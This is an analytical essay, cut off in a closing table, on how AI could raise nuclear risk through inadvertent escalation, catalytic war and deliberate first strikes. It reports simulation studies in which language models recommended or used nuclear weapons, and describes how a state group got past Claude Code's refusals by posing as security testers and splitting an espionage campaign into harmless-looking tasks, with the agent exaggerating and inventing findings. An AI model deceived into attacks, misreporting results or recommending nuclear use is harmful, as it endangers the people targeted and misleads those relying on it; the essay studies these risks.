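In the classic account, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, the American political scientist Barry Posen (1982) considered a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union on the alliance's northern flank. NATO would have wanted to sink the Soviet attack submarines that threatened its shipping. But the Soviet navy also kept ballistic-missile submarines in northern waters, and these were an important part of Moscow's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A Soviet admiral who lost contact with submarines of both kinds could not have known which kind NATO was hunting. Moscow might therefore have mistaken NATO's defense of its supply lines for the first stage of a campaign to disarm the Soviet Union.

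A decade later, Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare. He argued that ordinary conventional fighting can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without a mindless accident or anyone preferring nuclear war.

Posen named three main causes of inadvertent escalation, which Johnson (2021) later applied to AI in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its rivals less secure. The rivals cannot be sure that these steps are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm or mobilise in turn. The second is the "fog of war", the confusion about what is happening in a battle. The third is offensive military doctrine, which favours striking early at the enemy's forces and command posts, some of which may also support its nuclear weapons.

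Posen identifies pressures but does not estimate how often they would end in nuclear use. No two major nuclear powers have fought a large conventional war against each other, so the evidence comes mostly from war plans, smaller clashes and reasoning about what leaders would fear.

### Entanglement and the shared satellite

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has updated the argument for modern sensors and networks. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) examines the effects of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars, communication links, bases or missiles. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

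American early-warning satellites are the clearest case, because they watch for nuclear missiles but also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe how China or Russia might attack these satellites during a conventional war. China, for example, might disable them solely to help its conventional missiles get past American defences in the western Pacific. Officials in Washington, however, would learn that the United States had just lost part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming.

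Officials might conclude that China had blinded the satellites to prepare for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Even if they did not expect a strike, they might worry that losing the satellites would limit their options if the war later turned nuclear. American strategy includes plans for "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can hit the United States. This requires excellent sensors and communications, so officials who were losing them might feel they had to act while they still could. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

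The American response could then alarm China. Washington might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside the country, or threaten to use nuclear weapons, as the Pentagon did in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review for attacks on command and warning systems. China might disperse its mobile nuclear missiles to protect them, and Washington could mistake this for preparation to fire. Crisis instability is the fear of losing one's weapons and the temptation to use them first. Acton and colleagues think it currently applies more to China and Russia than to the United States, which has little reason to fear that either could disarm it.

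The problem is getting worse. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) points to more capable conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons, greater American reliance on shared equipment, and war plans that target the enemy's command systems. The United States also cut back-up nuclear command systems after the Cold War to save money, so each remaining system matters more.

According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that any attack on an entangled target quickly leads to disaster. But this is only partial evidence, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia could hardly have mistaken the strikes for the start of a nuclear attack. Russia would have found that possibility much harder to rule out if the United States had struck the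 same radar.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger of inadvertent escalation because they firmly believe that escalation would be deliberate. Acton and colleagues argue that this belief makes inadvertent escalation more likely. Leaders who hold it have little reason to prepare in peacetime, and in wartime they will tend to read an ambiguous strike as deliberate.

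### Tracking missiles and submarines

Mobile missiles and submarines survive by hiding. AI could help find them by searching satellite images, sonar recordings and other sensor data faster than human analysts. It could also guide uncrewed underwater vehicles, which navies might use more aggressively than crewed submarines because there is no crew to lose.

Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers and its rival can track and destroy each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Six launchers would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 60 would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. Those are poor odds for an attacker, since one surviving launcher could destroy a city. If the probability for each launcher rose to 99%, the chance of destroying all 60 would be 0.99^60, or about 55%.

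The country that owns the launchers does not know whether its rival's true tracking rate is 30%, 90% or 99%. If it overestimates the rival's software by even a few percentage points, it may believe that a nearly secure force is about to become useless. The rival's real capability determines how many weapons would survive an attack, but leaders' beliefs about that capability determine whether they feel they must fire first. Even poor tracking can therefore cause escalation.

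Acton added a preface to the 2018 article to make clear that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of the ability to retaliate, then or in the foreseeable future. American leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option of trying, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work. An AI system that displayed the supposed position of every enemy launcher could strengthen that misunderstanding, because a map that shows no uncertainty is easier to explain to a president than the error rates behind it.

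AI also makes it harder to correct an exaggerated fear of a rival's capabilities. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that governments can count ships, tanks and nuclear weapons, but have no comparable way to judge how a rival's AI would perform in battle. Even though bombers and missiles can be counted, Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. A government that wanted to prove its submarine-tracking software was bad would have to reveal its sensor data and its failures, and the rival might still suspect it of hiding a better system.

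The danger is probably greatest for small arsenals. With five launchers instead of 60, the 90% tracker in the example would have a 59% chance of destroying them all. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain fairly secure in the near term, but thinks that smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably a factor in China's nuclear build-up. A country could also respond by planning to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which Acton reported China was considering. That would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but would increase the risk from false alarms.

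### Faster operations

Militaries want AI mainly because it speeds up conventional war. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an Army unit used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days to deliver. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers.

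Iran has no nuclear weapons, but China and Russia do. In a war with either, a campaign on that scale would probably hit some equipment that also served nuclear forces. If only one target in 1,000 did, 10,000 strikes would hit about ten such targets. Some targets might be nuclear missiles that analysts had mistaken for conventional ones, a danger that Acton and colleagues raise. A slower campaign would give lawyers, diplomats and nuclear specialists more chance to notice a pattern of strikes that was alarming the enemy.

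Speed also affects the country under attack, whose leaders have to interpret many strikes at once. Johnson expects fast conventional fighting to speed up the cycle of action and reaction and leave fewer chances to de-escalate. The Cuban missile crisis shows the value of delay, because several of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days and officials later dropped them.

New missiles may shorten the time further. Boost-glide weapons ride a rocket to high altitude and then manoeuvre towards the target, using AI-enabled navigation, according to AI Frontiers. They can get much closer than a ballistic missile before radars detect them, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide instead of 15–30. The effect depends on the country's nuclear posture. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while China and India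 typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Separate storage delays a launch whatever the software does, as does requiring several officials to agree before anyone fires.

### Advice that favours action

Decision-support systems, which gather and rank information for a human who decides, can contribute to inadvertent escalation in less obvious ways. SIPRI divides their functions into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. Even a system that only describes could keep a planner from seeing that a strike might cross an escalation threshold. If its map labels a radar only as part of the enemy's air defences, the planner may approve a strike without learning that the radar also warns of nuclear attack.

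Intentions are harder to predict than physical events. Software can calculate where a missile will land because it obeys physical laws. Software may also detect that mobile launchers have left their base, but the movement alone does not show whether the enemy wants to protect them or fire them. In inadvertent escalation, the enemy's intention is usually what leaders most need to know.

Recommendations raise the further possibility that language models lean towards force. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving them roles in imaginary crises.

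### Language models in simulated crises

The first well-known experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries during a simulated 14-day crisis. The models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict, and all were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). A few runs ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but their game had no nuclear options.

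*Managing Escalation* also describes a test of models as foreign-policy advisers in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models in that test were most aggressive when they played the United States.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the experiment that drew the most attention, came out in February 2026 and had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and informed only the side whose action it had replaced.

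GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game that had a deadline. In one of these, it had been so restrained that Gemini 3 Flash predicted it would mobilise conventional forces on what became the last turn. But the approaching deadline had lowered GPT-5.2's threshold for using nuclear weapons, and the model chose a large nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war.

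In Payne's game, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. The models could reduce their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with humans, though not on nuclear use. Six models received the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had received in four classroom simulations, three about international crises and one about a wildfire. The models' choices matched the students' moderately well in the first round and much less in the second, when nearly everyone chose more severe actions.

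Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. The prompt presented the decision as a game, said the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The language of reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a follow-up test that kept the prompt in English, an instruction to reason in English led to launch recommendations in 93% of runs, while an instruction to reason in Japanese led to them in 37%.

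The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked each question five times.

| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use | Comparison with people |
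|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games; by model, 64–86% | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | Six, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 | Up to 63 decisions per model in round one and 45 in round two | No rate reported | Same choice as students in 25–54% of cases in round one, 16–33% in round two |
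| Touchent | Nine, from six providers | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | 0–100%, depending on model, scenario and language | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, from American and Chinese developers | 380,560 answers | Under 2% of escalation answers; nuclear threats in 8–22% | None |

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies that measured nuclear use. It recommended a launch in every English-language run of Touchent's main experiment, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Much of the difference is explained by how the studies were set up. Touchent removed the main practical reason for restraint, and Payne's game had a winner and a loser. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and always offered the option of not escalating. None of these percentages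 is a general rate at which language models choose nuclear use.

They also do not show that models are more warlike than people. AI Frontiers quotes a newspaper headline making that claim about Payne's experiment and calls it accurate, but the experiment had no human players. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but their record is a poor comparison because nobody can die in a game.

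Simulations can show how easily a model's advice changes. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, which an adviser who asked only once would not discover. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

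Simulations are much weaker evidence about the advice a government would receive. The Jensen study did not include options to message the enemy privately, consult allies or request more information, all of which matter in a crisis. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave differently from the public model it was built on. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these tests. Most importantly, the experiments measure what a model chooses and include no human leader, who might ignore its advice.

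### Would leaders listen?

AI Frontiers makes the fullest sceptical case, arguing that no government is likely to let AI decide on nuclear war, for technical, legal and above all political reasons. Enemies could manipulate the system's inputs, and there has never been a two-sided nuclear war to train it on. Existing laws and promises also call for human control.

The political argument is stronger because it does not depend on current technology. Leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. According to the article, they would not let software choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone make the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed delegating that decision would face public outrage, and an authoritarian one would be even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party,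 can authorize a nuclear launch.

Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. They use it to find and strike moving targets in a conventional war, while nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. On this view, humans would remain the cause of any nuclear war, and money spent on preventing a machine from starting one would be better spent elsewhere.

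This is a good argument against the idea that a government will hand the launch decision to AI, but a weaker one against inadvertent escalation, which assumes that humans decide at every step. AI Frontiers accepts much of this, warning that arms races, misperception and faster weapons could all make people more likely to start a nuclear war. It disagrees with other writers largely about which AI risks deserve attention.

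AI can help to form leaders' judgement even if, as the article also says, they would not blindly follow a machine's advice against it. For example, an analyst's AI-assisted estimate can influence a president who never consults a language model. SIPRI argues that decision-support systems affect nuclear risk mainly by weakening the conditions for human judgement, without removing the humans.

The influence of such advice on people is uncertain, and the best recent evidence partly supports the sceptics. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy an aircraft-identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier used with the public. The cadets trusted the algorithm's advice more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove this. An aircraft's identity is also easier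 to check than a rival's reasons for moving its missiles.

### Hotlines, notification and separation

Deterrence does little to stop a state from taking a step it does not regard as escalation, so the remedies for this category mostly try to make thresholds visible. A hotline, a direct link between governments or military commands, lets one side explain a move or the other complain about it. But a state that has crossed a threshold inadvertently does not know it has anything to explain. The country under attack would have to make the call, and would need to tell an enemy in the middle of a war that a particular satellite or radar was part of its nuclear system.

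Advance notification works better before fighting starts. In a war it would lose most of its value, since no commander will announce the next target. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia and the United States notify each other before massing ships or aircraft armed with cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets, and explain the reason for the deployment. A deployment aimed at a third country would then be less likely to look like preparation for an attack. Such a rule could also cover uncrewed submarine-hunting vehicles, though navies would resist disclosing where these vehicles operate.

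Separating nuclear from conventional systems would address the cause more directly. If one set of satellites warned of nuclear attack and another guided conventional defences, an enemy could strike the conventional set without affecting nuclear warning. But China may benefit from keeping the two mixed, because the danger of hitting a nuclear weapon discourages American attacks on its conventional missiles. Its missile force would also find the reorganisation difficult, and cost would be a major obstacle for Russia. Adding spare satellites and communication links may be more realistic. The systems would remain entangled, but losing one satellite would cause less panic.

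States can take some steps without an agreement. Acton proposes making a senior official responsible for the risk of inadvertent escalation in war planning, weapons purchases and crisis decisions. That official could require targeting software to flag strikes on equipment that may have a nuclear role and send them for slower human review. For systems that recommend actions, the work of Jensen and colleagues suggests asking the same question repeatedly, changing the order of the options and testing the exact system officials will use.

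Formal agreements could limit some of the weapons involved. Acton's proposals include a norm against cyber interference with command systems and a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important warning satellites. A US-Russian treaty could also limit long-range boost-glide weapons, which inspectors could count. Software that tracks submarines is harder to limit because inspectors cannot count it and its owner can improve it overnight. A state that fears for its submarines is therefore more likely to build more of them, or to put its missiles on higher alert, than to rely on a promise that nobody is tracking the submarines.

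## Outsiders who set off a nuclear crisis or take over another's system

A government or armed group might start a catalytic war, in which an outsider tricks two nuclear rivals into attacking each other. A forged video of a general ordering an attack could start such a war even if every computer involved worked properly. An outsider might also hijack somebody else's dangerous system, by corrupting it or taking control of it, and cause harm through it. An intruder who took control of a nuclear-armed underwater drone would be a hijacker even if the drone's owner had no rivals.

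One attack can both take over a system and set off a nuclear crisis, as when somebody plants false missile tracks in a warning network to make its owner retaliate. The two are still worth separating because they need different defences. A hotline might help a president who believes a forged video, but removing an intruder from a network requires computer security.

### The Cold War idea

Johnson writes in the Modern War Institute article that the main worry during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Such a war is called "catalytic" because the third party would start it and come out unharmed, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction.

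In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had explained in more detail than analysts how a war might start. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, for example, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against the Soviet Union.

Schelling argued that an accident or third-party "mischief" cannot cause a war by itself, because somebody still has to decide to fight. Leaders who can safely wait for better evidence have little reason to act on a doubtful report. Each side's worry that the other is in a hurry makes both more nervous. If Schelling is right, an outsider's chance of success depends at least as much on how vulnerable the rivals' forces are as on how good the trick is.

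Two years later, Donald Kobe devoted a journal article to the idea, *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). In Johnson's version, a terrorist group does not need a nuclear weapon to set off a nuclear crisis, so sceptics' doubts that it could get one do not apply.

### Three meanings of "catalytic"

The National Academies use the term for a state's first use of nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear threat to its own survival or an ally's. This definition does not require an outsider to trick anyone.

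The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" to describe a strategy in which a state keeps a few nuclear weapons mainly to make a superpower, usually the United States, step in on its behalf. MIT News gives Narang's examples as Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) adds South Africa. The state wants a powerful friend to settle the conflict, which is nearly the opposite of wanting two enemies to destroy each other.

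Johnson keeps the Cold War meaning but allows the third party to be a non-state group as well as a state. In the National Academies' scheme, such a war would probably be "misinformed", because leaders would act on false information. An estimate of the risk of "catalytic war" is therefore useless without a definition. The rest of this section uses Johnson's definition.

### What AI adds

Johnson's argument begins with forgery. A deepfake is a video, image or recording convincingly created or altered with AI. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Another, in 2023, made people believe that Vladimir Putin had declared a full mobilisation. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article that describes both, warns that a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear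 state that a first strike was under way.

In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, State A hires hackers to fake a video of State B's commanders planning a surprise attack on State C. The hackers leak it into State C's AI-assisted intelligence system. State C strikes first, and State B, afraid of losing its leaders, escalates. Because the AI system can collect and summarise far more material than analysts can check, the forgery may reach a minister as one line in an otherwise accurate briefing.

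An outsider can also forge data. Johnson imagines a group that floods social media and public mapping sites with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. The group would not need to break into any military computer, because intelligence agencies already watch those sites. An attacker might also use inputs designed to fool software that classifies sensor readings. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that such inputs can make a neural network misidentify false data with high confidence, so the system's confidence score would not alert an officer to the error. The 2019 paper reports partial defences but no solution.

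Cyberattacks are also hard to trace to their source. Johnson describes a "double-sided" attack, in which an outsider hits both rivals and makes each believe the other is responsible. During a crisis, leaders already expect the worst of each other and may not insist on firm proof. They may also have only minutes to decide, especially if their plans call for launching missiles before enemy warheads land. Johnson thinks the danger is greatest when leaders are not reasoning carefully, and too much information arriving too fast makes careful reasoning harder.

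The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that better forgeries will fool many more people. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. The story involved no AI, but it fooled Pakistan's defence minister, who replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Johnson also cites research suggesting that people accept a fake mainly because it fits what they already believe. Greater realism may therefore matter little to someone who is ready to believe a forgery, and rather more to a sceptical analyst whose job is to look for flaws.

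*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions during Sudan's war, finds that suspicion of deepfakes can also lead people to reject things that are true. If officials react the same way, a real video of a rival leader denying an attack might not calm them.

### The hoax call of November 2008

On 28 November 2008, two days into an attack by gunmen on Mumbai, someone telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, the president's staff put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. A security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The alarm lasted about 24 hours. A diplomat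 with knowledge of the calls confirmed the newspaper's report to Reuters.

There is good evidence that the caller was an impostor. Mukherjee denied making the call in his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). The US ambassador in Delhi believed him, even though an Indian official had first told the Americans that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. The ambassador suspected the official had been misled by talking points Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called. These details come from leaked American cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. Someone claiming to be Mukherjee also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American security checks stopped the call.

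The impostor's identity is much less certain. Pakistan's information minister said the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* quoted unnamed investigators who blamed Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said Sheikh had used a secret mobile phone and first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The Indian ministry then rang Pakistan to check. If so, the official number that Pakistan took as proof of a threat came from a sensible precaution by India. But India had denied that any call came from the ministry's phones, and Pakistan's military spokesman found the story about Sheikh unbelievable.

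Rice's memoir gives another explanation for Pakistan's alarm. In the passages that NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* quotes, Mukherjee told Rice that Pakistan's foreign minister had misread stern words in a real telephone conversation. That conversation took place on the same evening as the hoax, so both may have contributed.

The incident's category depends on which account is right. It was third-party exploitation if a militant was trying to worsen the crisis, and inadvertent if Mukherjee's real words were misread. Mukherjee suspected that people in Pakistan were promoting the story to draw attention away from the terrorists, which would make it a deliberate deception by one of the rivals. The evidence best fits a hoax by an outsider, but nobody has proved who the outsider was.

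The hoax was also a long way from causing a nuclear war. Dawn reported no preparation of nuclear weapons, and one senior official told the paper that war might not have been imminent. But a single caller apparently got a nuclear power to put armed fighters in the air. Zardari had last spoken to Mukherjee six months earlier, so the caller may not have needed a very good impression. AI could now closely copy a minister's voice, which would help most in fooling a listener who knew the minister well.

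### Hijacked AI outside the nuclear field

No public case involves an outsider taking over AI in a nuclear command system. The best-documented cases come from espionage and theft.

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators posed as security-firm employees testing their clients' defences and split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

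The group used accounts on a commercial service, so it was not an intruder in the usual sense. But it deceived the system into doing things that its owner had trained it to refuse, so the harmful intention came from an outsider. The line between misuse and takeover is also unclear when a customer tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon.

The AI also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

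The attackers in the Binance theft of October 2026 used an AI tool belonging to Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the cryptocurrency exchange's own account. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached one of these colleagues, who was looking for a new job, and held several rounds of interviews for a position at a fake company, with a coding test that contained malware.

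On 20 October the attackers used that second computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying wallets with stolen credentials, clearing the first five in four minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert says that the use of Binance's own AI tools in the hack exposed the risks of poorly secured AI in the workplace.

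### What carries over to isolated networks

Militaries keep their most sensitive networks separate from the internet, so much of what happened in these two cases would not work there. The spies' software sent thousands of requests, at times several a second, and the spies could see the results and correct its errors. An attacker who got malicious software into an isolated network might have no further contact with it. The software would have to run on equipment that its makers had probably never seen, and nobody could correct its errors.

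The Binance attackers also wanted a system to work as designed, by moving money when someone presented the right credentials. A nuclear launch normally needs several people as well as valid codes, so stealing one officer's login is much more likely to let an outsider read or change information than fire a missile.

Targeting people carries over better. Engineers at defence contractors also look for new jobs, and an attacker can spend months learning who works with whom. Even isolated systems need repairs and new software. The Modern War Institute article says missile submarines are especially vulnerable to malware while under construction or docked for maintenance and updates. Johnson doubts that command systems are as closed as their owners believe.

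An AI assistant inside such a network could make a small breach worse. It may need permission to search many databases and operate many tools to be useful, and an intruder who controls it could gain the same access. If a military kept the assistant off the internet but let it read everything on the network, the assistant would be protected from strangers but still vulnerable to a compromised employee.

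Isolating a network also doesn't protect it from false information in the data its owner deliberately brings in. A warning centre has to accept data from its sensors, and analysts have to consult foreign news and commercial satellite images. An outsider who wants to start a war may only need to get one convincing lie into the network, without having to take anything out as a thief would.

### How likely is a catalytic war?

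No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, as Johnson accepts. This suggests that such wars are rare, but it gives little evidence about whether a capable group would succeed if it tried to start one, because nobody knows how many have tried. Suppose there had been ten serious attempts since 1945, equally likely to succeed, and all had failed. At the 95% confidence level, that record would rule out only success rates above about 26%. A hundred failures would lower that limit to about 3%. AI could also increase the number of attempts by making them easier to carry out, even if each remained unlikely to succeed.

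A second objection is that nuclear states have several independent sources of warning. These make it hard to fake a missile attack, because a forged video does not register on infrared sensors or radar, and an attacker would have to corrupt several systems at once and make them agree. They offer less protection against a fake threat or a fake order. The caller in 2008 claimed only that India had decided to act, not that its aircraft were in the air, and radar cannot confirm or disprove a decision. The Pakistanis could watch for Indian preparations, but seeing none would not prove that none were coming.

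The culprit would also risk exposure. A small state that tried to make two nuclear powers fight could make enemies of both, and it might suffer from the fallout and economic collapse even if nobody found out. These risks probably deter most governments. They matter less to a group that welcomes mass death, or to a prisoner with little to lose.

Investigators often find culprits, but they need time. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the espionage campaign, and the FBI named a suspect within a week of the Binance theft. Dawn's sources said that they identified the 2008 caller within hours, but that is still much longer than a missile takes to fly between India and Pakistan. The prospect of being caught later can deter an outsider, but it doesn't help a leader work out whom to blame during the crisis.

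Catalytic war looks unlikely in quiet times, when leaders have little reason to believe a sudden threat and plenty of time to check it. The danger is much greater when two rivals are already close to war and at least one fears losing its weapons. AI makes it easier for an outsider to exploit such a crisis, but the crisis would still have to arise first.

### Authentication, confirmation and contact

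In the 2008 case, someone using Mukherjee's name called both the American and Pakistani governments. The Americans had specific checks and never put the caller through to Rice. Pakistani officials were supposed to take down the message and the number, consult the foreign ministry and the Indian high commission, and then call back, but they skipped these checks because of the crisis. Pakistan tightened its rules afterwards. Such rules have to be hard to waive, since the people most tempted to waive them will be those who think war is about to start.

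AI can clone voices and callers can fake the number on the screen, so an official who calls back to check should use a number from a list that the two governments agreed on in advance. Governments can also add a digital signature to official messages and videos to prove who issued them. But a signature would not help with footage presented as a leak, because a real recording of a secret meeting would not have one either.

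Analysts need to confirm leaked or anonymous material with an independent source that a forger is unlikely to have reached. If a video shows commanders planning an attack, analysts can look for fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and aircraft leaving their usual bases. They should also trace each report to its origin, because ten articles that repeat one forged video are only one piece of evidence. AI could help with this tracing, as long as it does not get all its information from the same contaminated source.

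*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has rebuilt its affected systems and cancelled the engineers' credentials. A military would find it much harder to rebuild a warning network during a crisis, so it has to look for weaknesses beforehand. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) recommends that other nuclear states copy the American "failsafe review", which Congress ordered to find better safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. States could also promise not to attack each other's command systems, but Johnson notes that this would do little to stop non-state groups.

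Direct contact between rivals counters an outsider's deception, which depends on each side believing something false about the other. In 2008 Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, was campaigning in his constituency when Rice tried repeatedly to reach him, and she began to worry that he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. India's denial then reached Pakistan partly through other countries. A direct line that was always staffed would have shortened the scare, if both sides could verify who was on the other end.

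Schelling wanted the two sides to be able to tell each other that something had gone wrong and ask for time to investigate. He also saw that by the time they uncovered the trick, both might have their forces on alert, and whichever stood down first would be briefly vulnerable to attack. He suggested that they agree on a schedule for standing down together and temporarily admit observers, who could confirm that each side was keeping to it.

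## Deliberate nuclear use

A leader may also choose nuclear war knowingly. SIPRI gives three main reasons. A government that expects a nuclear attack very soon may try to destroy the attacker's weapons first. A government that is losing a conventional war may use nuclear weapons to stop the enemy's advance, or fire a few to frighten the enemy into ending the war.

AI affects the last two reasons mainly through conventional warfare. States that consider their conventional forces inferior are more inclined to use nuclear weapons, so if AI gives one army a large advantage, its enemy has more reason to use them. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, for example, lists drones among the air attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

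An AI-driven economic boom would probably not be enough for a country to dominate a nuclear rival. In a 2026 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to make it give way on matters it cares about. The leading country would also have to be able to destroy or block its rival's weapons, and that ability would change the case for striking first.

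### The first-strike calculation

A leader who fears an attack can strike first or wait. Suppose the leader compares only expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will attack if the leader waits, and *W* the loss from that attack. Let *R* be the expected loss from the rival's retaliation if the leader strikes first, and *C* the other costs of starting a nuclear war, such as fallout, economic collapse and guilt over the deaths. Striking first looks better only if

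R + C < p × W

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than (R + C) ÷ W.

Suppose the rival has 300 weapons, and measure losses by the number that land. A surprise attack would destroy 90% of them, leaving 30 for retaliation, and the leader considers the other consequences of striking first as bad as ten more hits. Striking first therefore means a loss of 40. If the leader thinks the rival is 5% likely to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 15, so waiting is clearly better. At 30%, the expected loss from waiting is 90, and the same leader would strike. The break-even probability is 40 ÷ 300, or about 13%.

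The table changes the leader's other beliefs and keeps *C* at ten.

| What the leader believes | Hits after striking first | Hits if the rival strikes first | Striking first looks better if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
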